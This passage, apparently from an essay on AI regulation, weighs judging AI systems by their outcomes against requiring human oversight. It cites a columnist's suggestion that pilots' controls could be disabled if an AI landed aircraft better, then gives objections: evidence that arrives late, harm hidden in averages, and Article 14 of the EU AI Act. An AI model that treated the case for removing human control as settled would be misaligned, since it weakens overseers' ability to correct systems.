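A simpler test would be whether the system does less harm than the alternative. In KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows and Dialogues*, the columnist David Weinberger argues against putting a human in the loop when doing so makes the system less accurate. He suggests that if AI could land an aircraft using many more variables than a pilot can, it might be safest to turn off the pilots' controls. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments give this view some support.

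But good evidence about results often comes late, as with fatal crashes, or never, as with rejected job applicants. A better average can also hide worse results for one group.

Supporters of judging systems by their results can answer that effective oversight under Article 14 is also hard to measure. Regulators can use near misses as early evidence, and a court can hold a company liable for one injury without calculating its average safety. Judging by results works best where harm is frequent enough to count and money can largely repair it. Trading losses fit that description fairly well, but a mistaken air strike does not, because a law that judged the weapon only by its results would apply only after people had died.
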